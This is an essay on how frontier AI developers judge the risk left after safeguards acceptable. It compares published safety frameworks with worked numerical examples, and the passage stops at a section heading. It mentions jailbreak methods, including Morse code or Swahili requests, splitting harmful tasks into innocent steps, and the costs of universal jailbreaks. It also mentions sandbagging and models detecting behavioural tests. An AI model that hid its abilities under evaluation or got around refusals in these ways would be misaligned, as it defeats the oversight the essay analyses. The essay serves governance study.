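# How frontier AI developers decide that the risk left after safeguards is acceptable

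## What is residual risk, and what does it mean to accept it?

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Accepting it means that someone with the authority to decide chooses to go ahead despite that risk. Engineers and regulators have long applied both ideas to aircraft, dams and power stations. The same ideas now apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The newest models can help with laboratory biology and can find and exploit flaws in well-protected computer systems. Their safeguards are imperfect, so a developer that releases one is knowingly exposing the public to some risk.

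Many of these companies publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what the company will do about them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The survey dates the first policy to September 2023 and lists twelve companies with one by December 2025. Most of the policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical. A model at the High level could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented kind of threat.

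A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm from a model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. They also run classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers), monitor accounts, and restrict access. They usually combine several safeguards so that one may catch what another misses.

Harm can come from misuse, when a person deliberately uses the model to do damage, or from misalignment, when the model pursues aims or takes actions that its developer and users did not intend. The main technical worry about misuse is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are very simple. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists requests in Morse code and Swahili among those that have worked, though many current models resist them. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in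 a domain. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from a nonprofit that tests safeguards, sets the threshold at more than three quarters of those requests. An attacker building a weapon needs answers to many questions, so a reusable jailbreak is far more useful than a single answer.

### From threat to decision

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the usual sequence most explicitly. The developer first identifies a threat, meaning a plausible way the model could lead to severe harm. For example, a person with basic scientific training might try to produce a known pathogen and use the model to solve laboratory problems they couldn't solve alone. The developer then asks which abilities a model would need to provide that help, and sets a capability threshold at that level.

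Developers next test the model's capabilities. If a model refuses every question about pathogens, the tests show very little about what it can do, so OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones, in case a model crosses a main threshold before the next full round of tests. Developers use the results to assess inherent risk, which is the risk the model would pose without safeguards.

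If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer adds safeguards and tests them by attacking them. Red teams (people who try to break a system on its owner's behalf) look for jailbreaks, and automated tests run thousands of variations. The developer then uses the results to estimate residual risk. Google DeepMind considers how well the safeguards held, how widely it plans to release the model, how often people have attempted this kind of misuse, and what other public models already offer. For its more serious thresholds, it also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for the stated use.

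This step from test results to risk is the least mature part of the process. The *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that developers and outside researchers have "begun exploring" structured methods for it.

Someone then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If they decide it isn't, the developer strengthens the safeguards or narrows the release, then estimates the risk again. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a loop that ends only when the risk is acceptable.

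### A small example with numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people a year ask a model for serious help with a biological weapon, and that one in 10,000 people who get such help carries out an attack. Without safeguards, all 1,000 get help, so the inherent risk is 0.1 attacks a year, or one a decade.

Now the developer adds a classifier that blocks 97% of harmful requests. If each person asks once, 30 requests get through, and the expected rate falls to 0.003 attacks a year, or about one every 330 years.

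People who want a weapon will probably ask more than once. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is 26% for ten attempts. About 263 people then get through, and the expected rate is one attack every 38 years. With the same classifier, the residual risk is almost nine times higher than if each person tried once.

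Independence is an optimistic assumption. If somebody posts a universal jailbreak on a public forum, most of the 1,000 can use it, and the residual risk rises back towards one attack a decade. If the developer bans accounts after two or three blocked requests, the risk falls. A classifier's miss rate is therefore only one input to residual risk, and a 97% block rate does not mean that 97% of the danger is gone.

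### Why the risk does not reach zero

The developer in the example could make the classifier stricter so that it misses fewer attacks, but it would probably also block more harmless questions, and a classifier that blocked everything would leave no product. Suppose the model also receives 100 million harmless biology questions a year. If the classifier wrongly blocks one in a thousand, it makes 100,000 wrong refusals a year. If a stricter setting wrongly blocks one in a hundred, the number rises to a million, and many of those questions will have come from students, doctors and vaccine researchers.

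Better engineering improves this trade-off but cannot remove it, because people can send the same request for opposite purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a question about weaknesses in national plans for biological emergencies. A health official and an attacker could both send it, and the developer could not tell them apart from the text alone. An attacker can also split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps and ask for each in a separate conversation. Developers can respond by checking who is asking and giving the riskiest abilities only to people they trust, which reduces the risk but means fewer people can use those abilities.

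Attackers also keep inventing new methods, and developers can train a model against a failure only after someone has found examples of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one crowd-sourcing effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Defences have clearly improved since the early chatbots. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some kinds of request, the better-defended one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. But the institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested by then.

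More recent results are better for the strongest models. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. For xAI's Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every field tested cost $58. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, and it estimated that a universal jailbreak for them would likely cost more than $14,000. It cautioned that this was "not a certificate of safety", because it had tried only a representative set of attacks with its own tools. Even if the estimate is right, $14,000 is only a minor obstacle for an organised group, though it is a serious one for a lone amateur.

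Misalignment is harder to bound because nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", where a model behaves differently under evaluation than in real use, among the dangers it studies. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue in *Acceptable Misalignment* that full alignment is impossible in theory as well as in practice, because people disagree about which values should govern a machine and who should choose them, values change, and no one can fully encode them with all their exceptions. They write about robots that keep learning after release, but disagreement about values is just as much a problem for chatbots. They conclude that misalignment incidents will keep occurring, and that the useful question is under what conditions the remaining risk is acceptable.

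A developer can avoid the risk of public misuse by never releasing the model, but this gives up the benefits of release. The developer still has to protect the model from theft and monitor its behavior in internal use.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Discussions of a release often treat three questions as one: whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, whether its safeguards work as designed, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

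Whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is mostly a matter of measurement, and the answer alone does not decide whether the model is released. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later, OpenAI released the model broadly with strengthened protections, which it described in its *Safety overview* (2026). The Critical label describes what the model could do with the right tools and access, not the risk of the product with its safeguards on. Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) also separates the two. It uses "enabling capability thresholds" for the dangerous ability and "acceptable training or deployment thresholds" for whether a model with that ability can go ahead once it has safeguards.

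Whether safeguards work as designed is an engineering question, and answering it doesn't settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The classifier in the example may block the 97% its designers promised and still leave more risk than anyone should tolerate. A safeguard that falls short of its target may be good enough for a trial with fifty vetted biologists.

Current practice encourages the confusion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that companies rely on capability thresholds to determine whether risk is acceptable, and that overall risk acceptance "remains underdeveloped". Google DeepMind, for example, deems a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the company's thresholds. This is reasonable if the thresholds are set correctly, but it means that somebody already made the judgement about acceptable risk when setting them, perhaps without describing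 it that way.

Accepting residual risk is a judgement about values as well as facts. Two experts could agree that the model in the example will lead to one attack every 38 years and still disagree about releasing it. One might favour release because the model could help cure diseases, while the other might object that the people an attack would kill never agreed to the risk. In practice, the estimate of 38 years would be very uncertain. More testing would sharpen it but would not settle that disagreement.

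van Lier and colleagues try to say what would make acceptance defensible. The remaining risk should have credible limits, and a low probability is not enough if the harm would be catastrophic or irreversible. Someone should be able to justify the risk publicly, which depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can get protection or redress. The assessment should also stay open to change. They add, following the philosopher Behnam Taebi, that public acceptance of a technology does not prove its risks ethically acceptable, because people may simply lack information or alternatives.

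Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that its assessments involve "some level of subjective analysis", and it speaks of balancing safety with innovation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long pessimistic about advanced AI, is more critical. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that developers should estimate the total risk to society, including the chance that they fail to anticipate or detect a dangerous capability, and should halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. This would make the weighing explicit, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk to human life a given benefit justifies.

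### The parts of an acceptance decision

Any decision to accept residual risk needs an acceptance authority, the person or body entitled to make it. Safety engineers speak of a "risk owner" or duty holder. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that the risk owner either accepts a remaining risk or commits more resources to reducing it. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides after an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation.

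The authority needs an acceptance standard, a criterion that the residual risk must meet, because test results alone cannot show whether a model passes. The standard might be a number, a phrase such as "sufficiently minimized", a comparison with other products or a weighing of benefits. Under the British ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule, the decision takes into account what further reduction would cost.

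The evidence should address the residual risk of the actual release. OpenAI asks for a report that matches each route to severe harm with the safeguards against it, describes how well they work, assesses the remaining risk and notes the limits of the information. The company also commits to recording the advisory group's decision and reasoning. Such a record is most useful after something has gone wrong, because it can show whether the developer knowingly accepted a risk or never noticed it.

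Finally, a decision needs conditions for reopening it, because it covers a particular model, released in a particular way, against the attacks known at the time. OpenAI commits to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. It also makes a new assessment when it significantly changes how it offers a model, such as by letting customers retrain it. Google DeepMind may revise its estimates after incidents, and reassesses when a new version gains abilities that could undermine the earlier justification. In the numerical example, the published universal jailbreak would be a reason to reopen the decision, because it raises the risk from the accepted one attack every 38 years to one every ten.

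## How do developers' frameworks define acceptable risk?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish an acceptance standard, but none gives a maximum probability of disaster. Their standards are mostly short phrases, surrounded by rules about evidence and process. Across the industry, developers use five kinds of standard: qualitative levels, numerical limits, comparisons with other models, specified safeguards, and a weighing of risks against benefits. Most frameworks combine several. An outsider could tell that a developer had broken its own rule much more easily with some kinds than with others.

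### Qualitative levels

Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, OpenAI may deploy a model that reaches the High capability threshold only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical threshold, the same test also applies during development. In a May 2026 document on its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still uses the High and Critical levels.

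OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It does not say in its framework how unlikely such harm must be for the risk to be acceptable, for example whether a yearly chance of one in a hundred would be low enough, or one in a million. The standard does not cover smaller harms, though OpenAI says its other safety measures deal with many of them. Releasing a model that helped someone kill two hundred people would not, on that fact alone, breach the standard.

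OpenAI also limits which risks it applies the test to. It tracks a capability only if the capability could plausibly lead to severe harm, OpenAI can measure it, and the outcome was not achievable with the tools of about 2021. The damage must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. An earlier version of the framework covered political persuasion, which no longer qualifies. OpenAI now handles it through its usage policies and investigations of misuse.

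For a risk that does qualify, the company's Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It considers four inputs:

- how capable the model is
- what severe harms could follow, according to the threat model and any expert advice
- which safeguards are in place and how well they work
- how much risk already exists because other companies have deployed models with similar abilities, and what safeguards those models have

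OpenAI does not say how much weight each of these carries. The group can say it is confident and recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a different kind of release.

The case that misuse safeguards are sufficient can rest on three claims. The first, robustness, is that users can't get dangerous help because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks. The second, usage monitoring, is that even if the model sometimes helps, automated systems and staff catch the user before the harm grows too large. The third, trust-based access, is that the people who can reach the capability won't use it to cause severe harm. OpenAI wants every plausible known route to severe harm covered by at least one of these claims.

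Each claim needs its own evidence. For robustness, OpenAI suggests measuring how far red teams get with given resources, how often jailbreaks have turned up in past deployments, and what paid outside testers find. Tests of monitoring might cover how many harmful requests the monitors catch, how quickly staff respond, how long a known jailbreak stays unpatched, and how many accounts a red team can open without detection. To support a claim about access, the company might check customers' identities and add users gradually while watching for abuse.

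Since one of OpenAI's three claims can be enough, a working jailbreak doesn't by itself show a breach. If someone extracts help with a weapon and monitoring gets them banned a few minutes later, robustness has failed on that route but monitoring may have held. To show a breach, a critic would need to find a plausible route to severe harm that OpenAI knew about and that none of the three claims adequately covered. OpenAI could still dispute whether the coverage was adequate. Monitoring counts as sufficient if it stops users before "an unacceptable scale of harm" and within "an acceptable time frame", so OpenAI's explanation of acceptable risk is partly circular.

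Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, has the same circularity, though it sets out more of the decision. It has two tiers of capability threshold. At a "Critical Capability Level", a model could contribute to severe harm. The newer "Tracked Capability Levels" are lower and cover harm that is significant but less than severe. A model that reaches either tier gets a residual risk assessment. The company tests its security by trying to break into its own infrastructure, and tests the deployed model's safeguards through threat modelling and experiments. A safety case then informs the assessment of any model at a critical level.

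For misuse, Google DeepMind accepts the residual risk when two conditions hold. First, the deployment safeguards must have brought the risk to "an acceptable level", given factors such as how effective the safeguards are and the scope of the release. Second, the company must have adequate security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. The first condition applies only to external deployment, not to internal use or further development.

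Google DeepMind applies a different rule to a model that can do much of the work of machine-learning research. It no longer lists the scope of the deployment or the abilities of other public models among its factors. Instead, it considers the model's propensities (how it tends to behave), along with the effectiveness of the safeguards and the severity of related events. The condition on deployment safeguards also covers high-risk internal use. This makes sense because a misaligned model that helps build its successors could do serious damage without being released to the public. As with misuse, though, the company can continue development before the deployment safeguards are ready.

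At the tracked level for research and misalignment, Google DeepMind may also accept the risk if it judges that the model is "very unlikely" to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. Good evidence about the model's behaviour can therefore replace good safeguards. This approach relies heavily on behavioural tests, which a model might detect as tests.

Google DeepMind calls proportionality "central" to deciding whether a safeguard has reduced the risk enough. This could mean that bigger dangers call for stronger safeguards, which few people would dispute. It could also mean that the company can leave out a safeguard if it would reduce usefulness or slow progress too much for the risk it removes. The framework's reference to balancing safety with innovation suggests that Google DeepMind at least partly intends the second meaning, but the company doesn't indicate how much lost usefulness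 or delay would be too much.

An outsider could show a procedural breach by finding that the company had fully released a model at a critical misuse level without a safety case. It would be much harder to show that the residual risk exceeded the acceptable level, because the framework doesn't specify that level.

Meta and Amazon used simpler rules in the frameworks they published in February 2025. Amazon committed not to deploy a model that exceeded its critical thresholds without appropriate safeguards, which leaves the same gap. Meta sorted models by how much they would help someone carry out a catastrophic scenario. It would not release a model that gave significant help until safeguards had reduced the risk to a moderate level, meaning that the model no longer gave such help. In principle, researchers could test this by giving one group of novices the safeguarded model and another group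 only ordinary tools, setting both a harmless task that needs the same laboratory skills as the dangerous one, and seeing whether the first group did much better. This would give people a measured result to discuss, though they would still disagree about how large a difference counts as significant.

### Numerical limits

xAI went furthest towards numbers. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, it said it would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It set a second limit for loss of control: a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether a model will lie when a prompt gives it a reason to. Anybody with access to the model and the test questions could check for a breach by running the test again.

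These limits are clear, but they apply to test scores, which are only loosely related to risk. At a 5% answer rate, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 40% chance of at least one success. The score also depends on how the testers write the queries. A model could refuse nearly every plain request and still answer when someone uses a cheap universal jailbreak, like the $58 one that FAR.AI found for Grok 4.5. The honesty limit looks lenient, since a model could lie in 49% of the test cases and pass, but the test is designed to elicit lies and so overstates how often models would lie in ordinary use.

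OpenAI also appears to set thresholds for its safeguards. Under its framework, staff choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and "an efficacy threshold" it should reach. OpenAI publishes some of these measurements. In September 2026, it announced that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it gave no threshold alongside the score, so a reader can't tell whether Astra passed easily, barely passed, or fell short and relied on other safeguards.

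Developers are more willing to use numbers for dangerous capabilities than for acceptable risk. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical AI self-improvement is whether a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a comparable threshold for automated research, which a model crosses if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. Anthropic also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include the automation of research.

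Anthropic's experience with this threshold shows how hard it is to define a numerical threshold well. The company revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. One problem was how to treat a case in which AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that such a case would not meet the threshold, and said that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". An acceptable probability of catastrophe would be even harder to define, because it has no measurable equivalent of the overall pace of progress.

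### Comparisons with other models

A developer can avoid choosing an absolute level of risk by comparing its model with others. OpenAI's fourth input and one of the factors in Google DeepMind's misuse rule are both comparisons of this kind. Google DeepMind reasons that releasing its model probably adds little risk if other public models are as capable and have few safeguards. It also considers that the security of a model's weights may be adequate if it matches or exceeds the security of similar models.

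Running the same test on both models could show that a comparison was false. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of a universal jailbreak, for example, were more than 200 times higher for the strongest model it tested in July 2026 than for the weakest. A developer whose model was among the weakest could not credibly claim to match the best. The security of model weights is much harder to compare, because outsiders cannot test it by attacking each company's servers, and developers have good reasons not to publish the details.

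The weakness of defining acceptable risk by comparison with other developers is that the standard changes when their practices do. If every developer spent less on security, each could still match the others while the chance of theft rose for all of them. The three largest developers all have provisions that apply when rivals have weaker or stronger safeguards, and these can change how much risk a company will accept.

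### Specified safeguards

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a firmer rule. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". That phrase is no more precise than OpenAI's, but Anthropic made it more specific through its AI Safety Levels, sets of technical and operational measures for models with particular dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, recounts that in the first version of the policy Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level.

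A breach of a firm rule is easy to describe. The model has crossed the threshold, and the company lacks a particular control that the standard requires. Because a firm rule can stop a release, a developer that struggles to meet it has a reason to change it. Anthropic loosened the details of its rules more than once. In October 2024 it replaced some of the specific measures for its third safety level with outcomes that the measures had to achieve. In May 2025 it stopped requiring security at that level to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees capable of stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that a universal jailbreak was a more likely way for large numbers of people to get unguarded access. That reasoning may well be right. The old wording was specific enough that outsiders could see which protection the company had dropped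 and argue about the reason.

In version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic went much further and dropped its commitment to bring its models' risk down to an acceptable absolute level whatever other developers do. It now separates what it plans to do as a company from what it recommends for the whole industry. These changes remain in version 3.4, which took effect in July and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December.

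Anthropic gives two main reasons. The first is that the risk to society depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones might determine how fast AI advances. The second is that Anthropic found it "overly rigid" to list the controls future models would need. It now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make and the attackers that argument should address. For example, if a model could help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation itself but says it can't guarantee that it will.

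The first reason, that pausing could make the world less safe, would support a change of policy even if a company knew exactly how dangerous its model was. The difficulty of measuring risk therefore can't fully explain Anthropic's move away from a fixed standard.

Some specified safeguards remain. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving the protections of its third safety level for models that could help with known biological or chemical weapons. These include classifiers at least as robust as its original Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it built to resist jailbreaks. Anthropic could test this by running the same attacks against the old and new classifiers. If the new ones let more attacks through, it would have broken the commitment, regardless of how anyone judged the overall risk.

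### Weighing risks against benefits

Anthropic has replaced the old rule with a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. In each report, the company must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards for each threat, then assess the overall risk and explain "whether, and if so why" it believes the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk because of other developers' models.

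These clauses do not require Anthropic to stop if its report finds the risks unjustified. Such a report would still meet the requirement to explain "whether" they were justified. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, must approve the report and then decide on any plans for deployment or development. They would presumably find it hard to publish an unfavourable report and carry on, and Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer. But this is weaker than its earlier commitment not to deploy models if safeguards were missing.

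Anthropic also does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. Each report covers the models that are public on a given date, along with some that the company uses internally, so a model may have been on sale for months before a report covers it. If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model, but the requirement does not specify a level of risk that the analysis has to show.

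Someone could show that Anthropic had breached the process if it went more than six months without a report or left out the risk-benefit explanation. Showing that it had weighed harm against benefit wrongly would require estimates of both on a common scale. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) grades its conclusions about misalignment in words. Its headings describe one type of hidden misalignment as "very unlikely" and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Such terms can help readers compare threats, but not calculate whether a benefit such as a faster cure for cancer outweighs the risk.

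Anthropic has adopted something like the weighing that MIRI called for, but without an automatic halt when the risks exceed the benefits. Microsoft set a firmer limit in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025. It also considers a model's benefits alongside its residual risk, but it said it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently mitigate. An observer could identify a breach if Microsoft admitted to such a risk and proceeded anyway, but would otherwise have to argue again about what counts as sufficient mitigation.

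Google DeepMind weighs benefits against risks for one specific decision, whether the security around a model's weights is adequate. It may decide that the security is adequate if the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Anyone can download openly released weights, so protecting them from theft no longer serves a purpose. A mistaken release would also be very hard to reverse, because the company can't recall the copies.

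### Are the phrases too vague to fail?

Developers applying these standards to the same facts could reach quite different conclusions. In section 1's invented example, a classifier blocked 97% of individual harmful requests, and persistent users brought the expected rate to one attack every 38 years. If xAI's test queries resembled those requests, the model would meet its limit, because only 3% would get through and the limit is 5%. OpenAI would first consider the size of the attack. An attack that killed fifty people would fall below its definition of severe harm, but if the attack would kill thousands, its Safety Advisory Group would have to decide whether one every 38 years was sufficiently improbable. Google DeepMind might find the same risk easier to accept if a rival had already released a similar model with few safeguards. Anthropic could meet its commitment on classifiers without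 calculating the expected rate of attacks, but in its next Risk Report it would have to say whether the benefits, including answers to 100 million harmless biology questions a year, justified the risk.

xAI's numerical threshold is the only standard that can be applied without further judgement, but it leaves out most of what determines the risk. Critics of the other frameworks say they leave so much to judgement that they no longer set a real standard. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls OpenAI's High standard "super vague". It argues that sufficiently minimizing the risk sounds like the right requirement for any dangerous capability level, so the phrase doesn't explain what the High level in particular requires. The critique approves of the general direction of the misuse safeguards, but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance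 would suffice".

The release of Astra supports this criticism. In 2025 OpenAI had said that it would halt development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the company concluded that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as future work. OpenAI did pause some training and strengthen its safeguards. Two weeks later it announced that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the same phrase it uses for High models. It said that safeguards for Critical models must "robustly prevent" malicious use and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model itself. These aims are sensible and more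 detailed than the framework, but they don't specify how much malicious use must be prevented or how quickly harmful actions must be detected and contained.

The developers reply that the science isn't ready for anything more exact. Google DeepMind gives this as the reason its assessments are partly subjective. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more confident, saying that version 2 brought "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimize a risk in practice. Version 2 added a good deal, including the Safeguards Report, which matches each route to severe harm with the measures against it. But most of the additions cover what evidence the company should collect and who should review it, rather than how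 good the evidence has to be.

The argument that the science is too immature for numerical limits is convincing for probabilities. Nobody has a good way to estimate the yearly chance that a given model will contribute to a biological attack, so whether a model met a published limit of one in 10,000 would depend mostly on how optimistic the company's analysts were. A precise limit can also be set on the wrong measure, as with xAI's answer rate. Anthropic's trouble with its research threshold is further evidence that developers aren't simply refusing to write down numbers they already know.

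It is less convincing about the results of safeguard tests, which developers already measure. OpenAI can count how many hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak, what share of harmful requests its monitors miss, and how long a known jailbreak goes unfixed. Under its framework, staff are to set a threshold for each safeguard. The company could publish some of these thresholds before testing begins and commit to delaying the release if the model falls short. Attackers might learn something from the thresholds, and a company might train its safeguards to pass the announced test while neglecting other attacks. But OpenAI already publishes results such as Astra's 91.5%, so attackers would probably learn little more from a pass mark for the same evaluation.

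For now, the clearest breaches that outsiders could hope to prove are procedural, such as a missing safety case, a late Risk Report or a release without a Safeguards Report. Procedural rules make it harder for a company to release a dangerous model without anyone having looked at the risk. But a company could follow all of them and still accept a risk that most people would reject. Outsiders who objected would have to argue that the company's judgement was wrong, because the published standard would rarely be precise enough to prove it.

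## Can a developer accept more risk because its competitors do?

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what already exists. If a similar model with weaker safeguards is available, people who want dangerous help can use that one, so a developer can argue that its own release adds very little risk. It can also argue that its safeguards now prevent very little harm, since anyone its model refuses to help will get that help elsewhere.

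In section 1's invented example, 1,000 people a year sought serious help with a biological weapon, and one in 10,000 of those who got it carried out an attack. Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. If all 1,000 people know about it and can easily switch, the expected rate is one attack a decade whatever the careful developer does. If instead 400 of them have never heard of the rival's model or can't get it running, only the other 600 can use it. About 105 of the 400 get past the careful developer's safeguards after ten attempts each, so the expected rate is one attack every 14 years. Without those safeguards, it is one a decade. Dropping the safeguards therefore adds either nothing or about 40% to the expected rate of attacks, depending on what attackers know and how easily they can switch.

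Measuring risk against a baseline is often sensible, because nobody can estimate the absolute probability of a rare catastrophe well. The choice of baseline matters a great deal, though, because one based on a competitor's latest model changes with each new release. A rival's release can't change OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which OpenAI defines by how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021.

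*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least six companies refer to competitors' models in their frameworks, explicitly or implicitly, and describes this as unusual. An aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. European transport regulators compare new systems with existing ones, but require the new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. British safety law similarly treats an industry's good practice as a minimum.

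### Three versions of the rule

OpenAI has the most tightly drawn rule. Under section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework, which it added in April 2025, it may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer develops or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it must then meet three conditions:

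- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim

The last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but OpenAI could still weaken its safeguards to nearly that level. A universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $58 in July 2026, so safeguards that cost $100 to defeat would have counted as more protective than Grok's. Only the first condition would prevent OpenAI from weakening its safeguards that much, and OpenAI doesn't define "a meaningful increase".

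Google DeepMind doesn't need a special clause, because it counts other public models in its ordinary judgement of misuse risk. Unlike OpenAI, it doesn't require itself to confirm how weak a rival's safeguards are or to keep its own stronger. In February 2025 it also said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but still says that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry uses them. This is most plausible for the security of model weights, because a thief who can't break into one company may be able to steal an equally capable model from another.

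Anthropic has changed its rule the most. In 2023 it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk. It would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Both were exceptions to a firm commitment, which Anthropic replaced in version 3 of its policy with some narrower ones that depend on what its competitors do.

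An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. In the first, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, again delaying as needed. In the third, a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

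"Highly capable" means that the model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, so neither promise to delay covers a model that is dangerous only because it helps people make biological weapons. There is also no promise to delay when several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards or won't reveal what it has, which may be the most likely situation.

If OpenAI can't tell how good a rival's safeguards are, it can't use section 4.3 and must keep its own safeguards. The same uncertainty has the opposite effect at Anthropic, because it leaves the company without the strong evidence that would oblige it to delay.

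If Anthropic relies on marginal risk while judging that the risk from the whole industry is high, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and describe how the comparison affected its decision. The report must also set out the benefits of continuing and list what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board, as well as from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

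Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model counts as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two companies had equally capable models, neither would count as critical, because an attacker could use either one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

### How small additions become a large risk

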